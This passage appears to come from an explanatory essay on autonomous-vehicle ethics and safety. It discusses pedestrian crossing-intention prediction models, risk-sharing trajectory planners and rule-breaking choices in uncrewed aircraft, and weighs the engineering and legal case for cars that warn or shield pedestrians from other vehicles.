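At 50 km/h a car travels 13.9 m per second, so 1.5 seconds of extra warning is worth about 21 m of road. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car that takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car covers 6.9 m before it starts to brake, which leaves 8.1 m. It hits the pedestrian at

√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 8.1) ≈ 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

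If the car had predicted the step 1.5 seconds earlier, it would have had 36 m in which to stop, and could have done so by braking at about 3.3 m/s², less than half as hard. Gentle braking also makes false alarms less disruptive, because a car that slows slightly for someone who stays on the kerb loses only a little time.

Researchers usually test predictions of pedestrian behaviour on PIE and JAAD, two collections of video filmed from cars in traffic. *TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) presents a model that uses a pedestrian's recent positions, the car's speed and images of the scene to predict whether the pedestrian will start to cross between one and two seconds later. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 m in that time.

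Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add the pedestrian's body pose in *MTF-Net* and report slightly better results than the 13 earlier models they list. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) presents another model, ADAPT. In the table, recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicted, and precision is the share of its crossing predictions that were correct.

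| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTF-Net | PIE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| MTF-Net | JAAD | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| ADAPT | PIE | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| ADAPT | JAAD, all pedestrians | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Accuracy overstates how good these models are, because most pedestrians in such videos do not cross. Judging by ADAPT's figures in the last row, a program that always predicted "not crossing" would be right about 82% of the time. ADAPT was right 91% of the time, but it missed more than a fifth of the crossings, and a quarter of the crossings it predicted did not happen.

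If the car fails to predict that a pedestrian will step out, it can still brake when it sees them do so, and may avoid a collision. It only loses the extra 21 m that a correct prediction would have given it.

Results also get worse in unfamiliar traffic. Landry and Akhloufi point out that many models do well on the dataset they were trained on but much worse on another. They trained their own model on PIE and JAAD together and tested it on each, which is fairer but doesn't show how the model would perform in a new city. In *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD*, Bokkasam and Gangisetty (2025) tested existing models on video from Indian roads, where many crossings have no signals and other objects often hide pedestrians. Performance fell by up to 15%.

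### How a planner can share out risk

Every path a car takes distributes risk. If it passes a cyclist closely to stay clear of an oncoming lorry, the cyclist bears more of the risk and the passengers less. Geisslinger and colleagues make this distribution explicit. For each road user they calculate

R = p × H,

where p is the probability of a collision with the car and H is the expected harm, from 0 to 1.

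The harm from a collision depends mainly on how abruptly it changes someone's velocity. If a car of mass M hits a stationary pedestrian of mass m at speed v, the pedestrian's velocity changes by v × M/(M + m), and the car's by v × m/(M + m). At 50 km/h, a 1,500 kg car changes the velocity of a 75 kg pedestrian by about 48 km/h and its own by about 2 km/h. An S-shaped curve fitted to American crash records converts this change into a level of harm. The formula deliberately ignores age and sex, which prevents the car from ranking people by them but also makes it underestimate the danger to a frail 82-year-old.

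The planner rejects any trajectory above a maximum acceptable risk, unless every trajectory is above it. It might stay behind a cyclist, for example, because overtaking would be too dangerous. Four other principles determine the cost of risk:

- **Bayes:** reduce the average risk.
- **Equality:** reduce the differences between people's risks.
- **Maximin:** reduce the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
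- **Responsibility:** give less weight to the risk of someone who created the danger.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to public debate and use equal weights in their tests. Equal weights can make the planner put one person at risk without making anyone safer. Suppose a cyclist has a risk of 0.10 and the car's passenger has none. The average is 0.05 and the difference is 0.10, for a total of 0.15. On a second path, the cyclist's risk is the same, but the passenger has a risk of 0.05. The average rises to 0.075 and the difference falls to 0.05, for a total of 0.125. If the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the planner chooses the second because its total is lower. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, a designer can avoid it by giving equality less than half the weight of the average.

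The responsibility principle is meant to discourage people who know that driverless cars will stop from running in front of them. As printed in 2022, its formula could make a car dangerous to these people. The planner divides the total risk by the number of road users but does not divide the discount for responsibility. With three road users, a pedestrian's risk R adds R/3 to the average. If she is half responsible, the discount subtracts R/2, so the quantity the planner minimizes falls as her risk rises. The formula is probably missing a division, since according to the paper the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

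In 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" planner that considered only the risk to its own car and with one that ignored risk. The team left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one, while the risk to the car was similar. This is weak evidence that the ethical planner protects people, because it was designed to reduce the same calculated risk. The harm in simulated accidents is a better test. They report that it mostly followed the same pattern, but harm to everyone outside the car, taken as one group, was similar under both planners. They attribute this similarity partly to the small number of accidents.

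Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that a planner should also consider how predictable the car is to others. A driver who has the car in her blind spot cannot anticipate that it will cut in front of her, even if the car's sensors show plenty of room. Their planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's path and includes that uncertainty in its estimate of that person's risk.

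They simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a highway. An "egoistic" planner counted only the risk to the car, an "altruistic" one counted only the risk to other road users, and a "collective" one averaged the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner increased the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk, because it put the car at much greater risk without consistently protecting others any better.

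In one merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when the other drivers could easily predict the car's path, and waited for a wider gap when they could not. But the researchers set the drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict a driverless car are still at an early stage. They also left out collisions between other road users, so even the altruistic planner would not protect the woman from the overtaking car.

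### Breaking a rule when every plan breaks one

A car may have to break a traffic rule to protect someone, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid a child. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues studied this kind of decision in uncrewed aircraft. Their program normally uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air. When no plan applies, or the one it tried has failed, it requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

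The program compares the most serious violation in each plan. If two plans tie, it compares the next most serious, and so on. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe place to land:

| Landing place | Concerns at risk, with severity |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
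| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The program rejects the field with people because landing there involves a violation of severity 5, the worst. The worst violation in each of the other two plans has severity 4, but only the field with power lines also has a violation of severity 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

In another scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The program turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The program then breaks the rule and turns left, and when that fails too, it returns to base. Dennis and colleagues used model checking to explore every order in which these plans could succeed or fail. They proved that the program violates a concern only if every other untried plan violates one at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states. *Formal verification of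 ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) includes the same caveat that applies to the Bristol proofs, that the program chooses the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs".

A third scenario shows how easily a ranking can go wrong. The uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on the runway while a crewed aircraft is crossing ahead. The paper's text gives hitting the crewed aircraft a severity of 4 and damaging the uncrewed one a severity of 1, but the program listing swaps these numbers. With the listed numbers, the program would drive straight at the crewed aircraft. Dennis and colleagues report that it turned left towards the runway lights, so the mistake is probably only in the listing. Their proofs covered only the intruder scenario, so they would not have caught the mistake.

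The method would need two changes for a car that protects other people. First, the car would need to combine the method's ranking with probabilities like those Geisslinger and colleagues use. The method records whether a plan might violate a concern but not how likely that is, so a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person counts as much as a near certainty. Almost any path through a busy street carries some chance of hitting someone.

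The program also considers ethics only when its ordinary plans fail. A car stopped at a crossing already has a working plan, so it would not search for another, even if a second car were about to hit the pedestrian in front of it. An engineer would have to make danger to other people trigger a search for new plans.

### Protecting someone from another car

If engineers made that change, the stopped car could sound its horn or shield the woman by pulling across the next lane. The numbers here are invented. If the car does nothing, she has a 30% chance of being hit, with a harm of 0.8. Sounding the horn halves that chance. Pulling across reduces it to 2%, but creates a 50% chance that the second car hits the stopped car, with a harm of 0.1 each to the passenger and the other driver.

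| Action | Risk to the woman | Risk to the passenger | Risk to the other driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.240 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Sound the horn | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Pull across | 0.016 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.116 |

Shielding has the lowest total by a very small margin. Its advantage is much larger under the equality principle, because the average difference between two people's risks is 0.023, compared with 0.080 for the horn. But the passenger would have been in no danger if the car had stayed where it was, so if the crash injures her, the car has harmed her even by the strict definition of Beckers and colleagues.

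Passengers might refuse to use such a car. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a study that found passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others. A shielding function saves nobody if people avoid the cars that have it. A designer could limit the risk the car may impose on its passengers, or allow shielding only when the car is empty. With no passenger, the total for pulling across falls to 0.066, which makes the case for it much stronger. The other driver still bears some risk, but is also the one about to hit the woman.

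Sounding the horn puts the passenger at no direct risk, so it is the better function to try first. The main problem is false alarms. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) describes a model that predicted 81% of the crossings in a difficult test set but wrongly flagged 39% of the people who did not cross. That error rate may be acceptable if the car only slows slightly, but sounding the horn at four in ten people who are staying on the kerb would be too disruptive. The horn could also startle the woman into stopping in the second car's path.

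The law gives manufacturers little reason to add either function. Geisslinger and colleagues quote a United Nations framework document under which an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". That wording covers risk the vehicle causes, and the stopped car does not cause the danger from the overtaking one. Geisslinger and colleagues also say that motorised road users have a special responsibility to protect weaker ones, but they base this on the danger motor vehicles bring to the road, and their planner applies it only to collisions involving the car it controls.

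Duties to rescue also differ between countries. German criminal law requires people to help in an accident if they reasonably can, while English law generally imposes no such duty on strangers. These duties apply to people, so if nobody is driving, lawmakers would have to decide whether a duty to rescue falls on the passenger, the operator or the manufacturer.

Doing nothing is legally safer for the manufacturer. If the car pulls across and the second car hits it, investigators can trace the crash to a manoeuvre selected by the software. If the car stays where it is and the second car hits the woman, most of the blame will probably fall on the second driver. A law could protect manufacturers from claims over reasonable rescues, much as Good Samaritan laws protect people who give first aid. The law would also need to compensate anyone injured in a needless rescue.

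Another objection is that a hacker could use the shielding function to make a car pull out in front of others. Winfield's doubts about putting ethical rules in driverless cars therefore apply most strongly to shielding.

Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, which protects pedestrians from the car itself. The risk-sharing planners have run only in simulation, and the aircraft program chose among plans that researchers had written for each scenario. None of these systems warns a person about somebody else's vehicle or shields them from it, though a manufacturer may have developed such a function without publishing it.

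The easiest version to introduce would probably be a stopped car that flashes its hazard lights when someone is crossing in front of it and another vehicle is approaching from behind. The car would not have to move, and a false alarm would do little harm.
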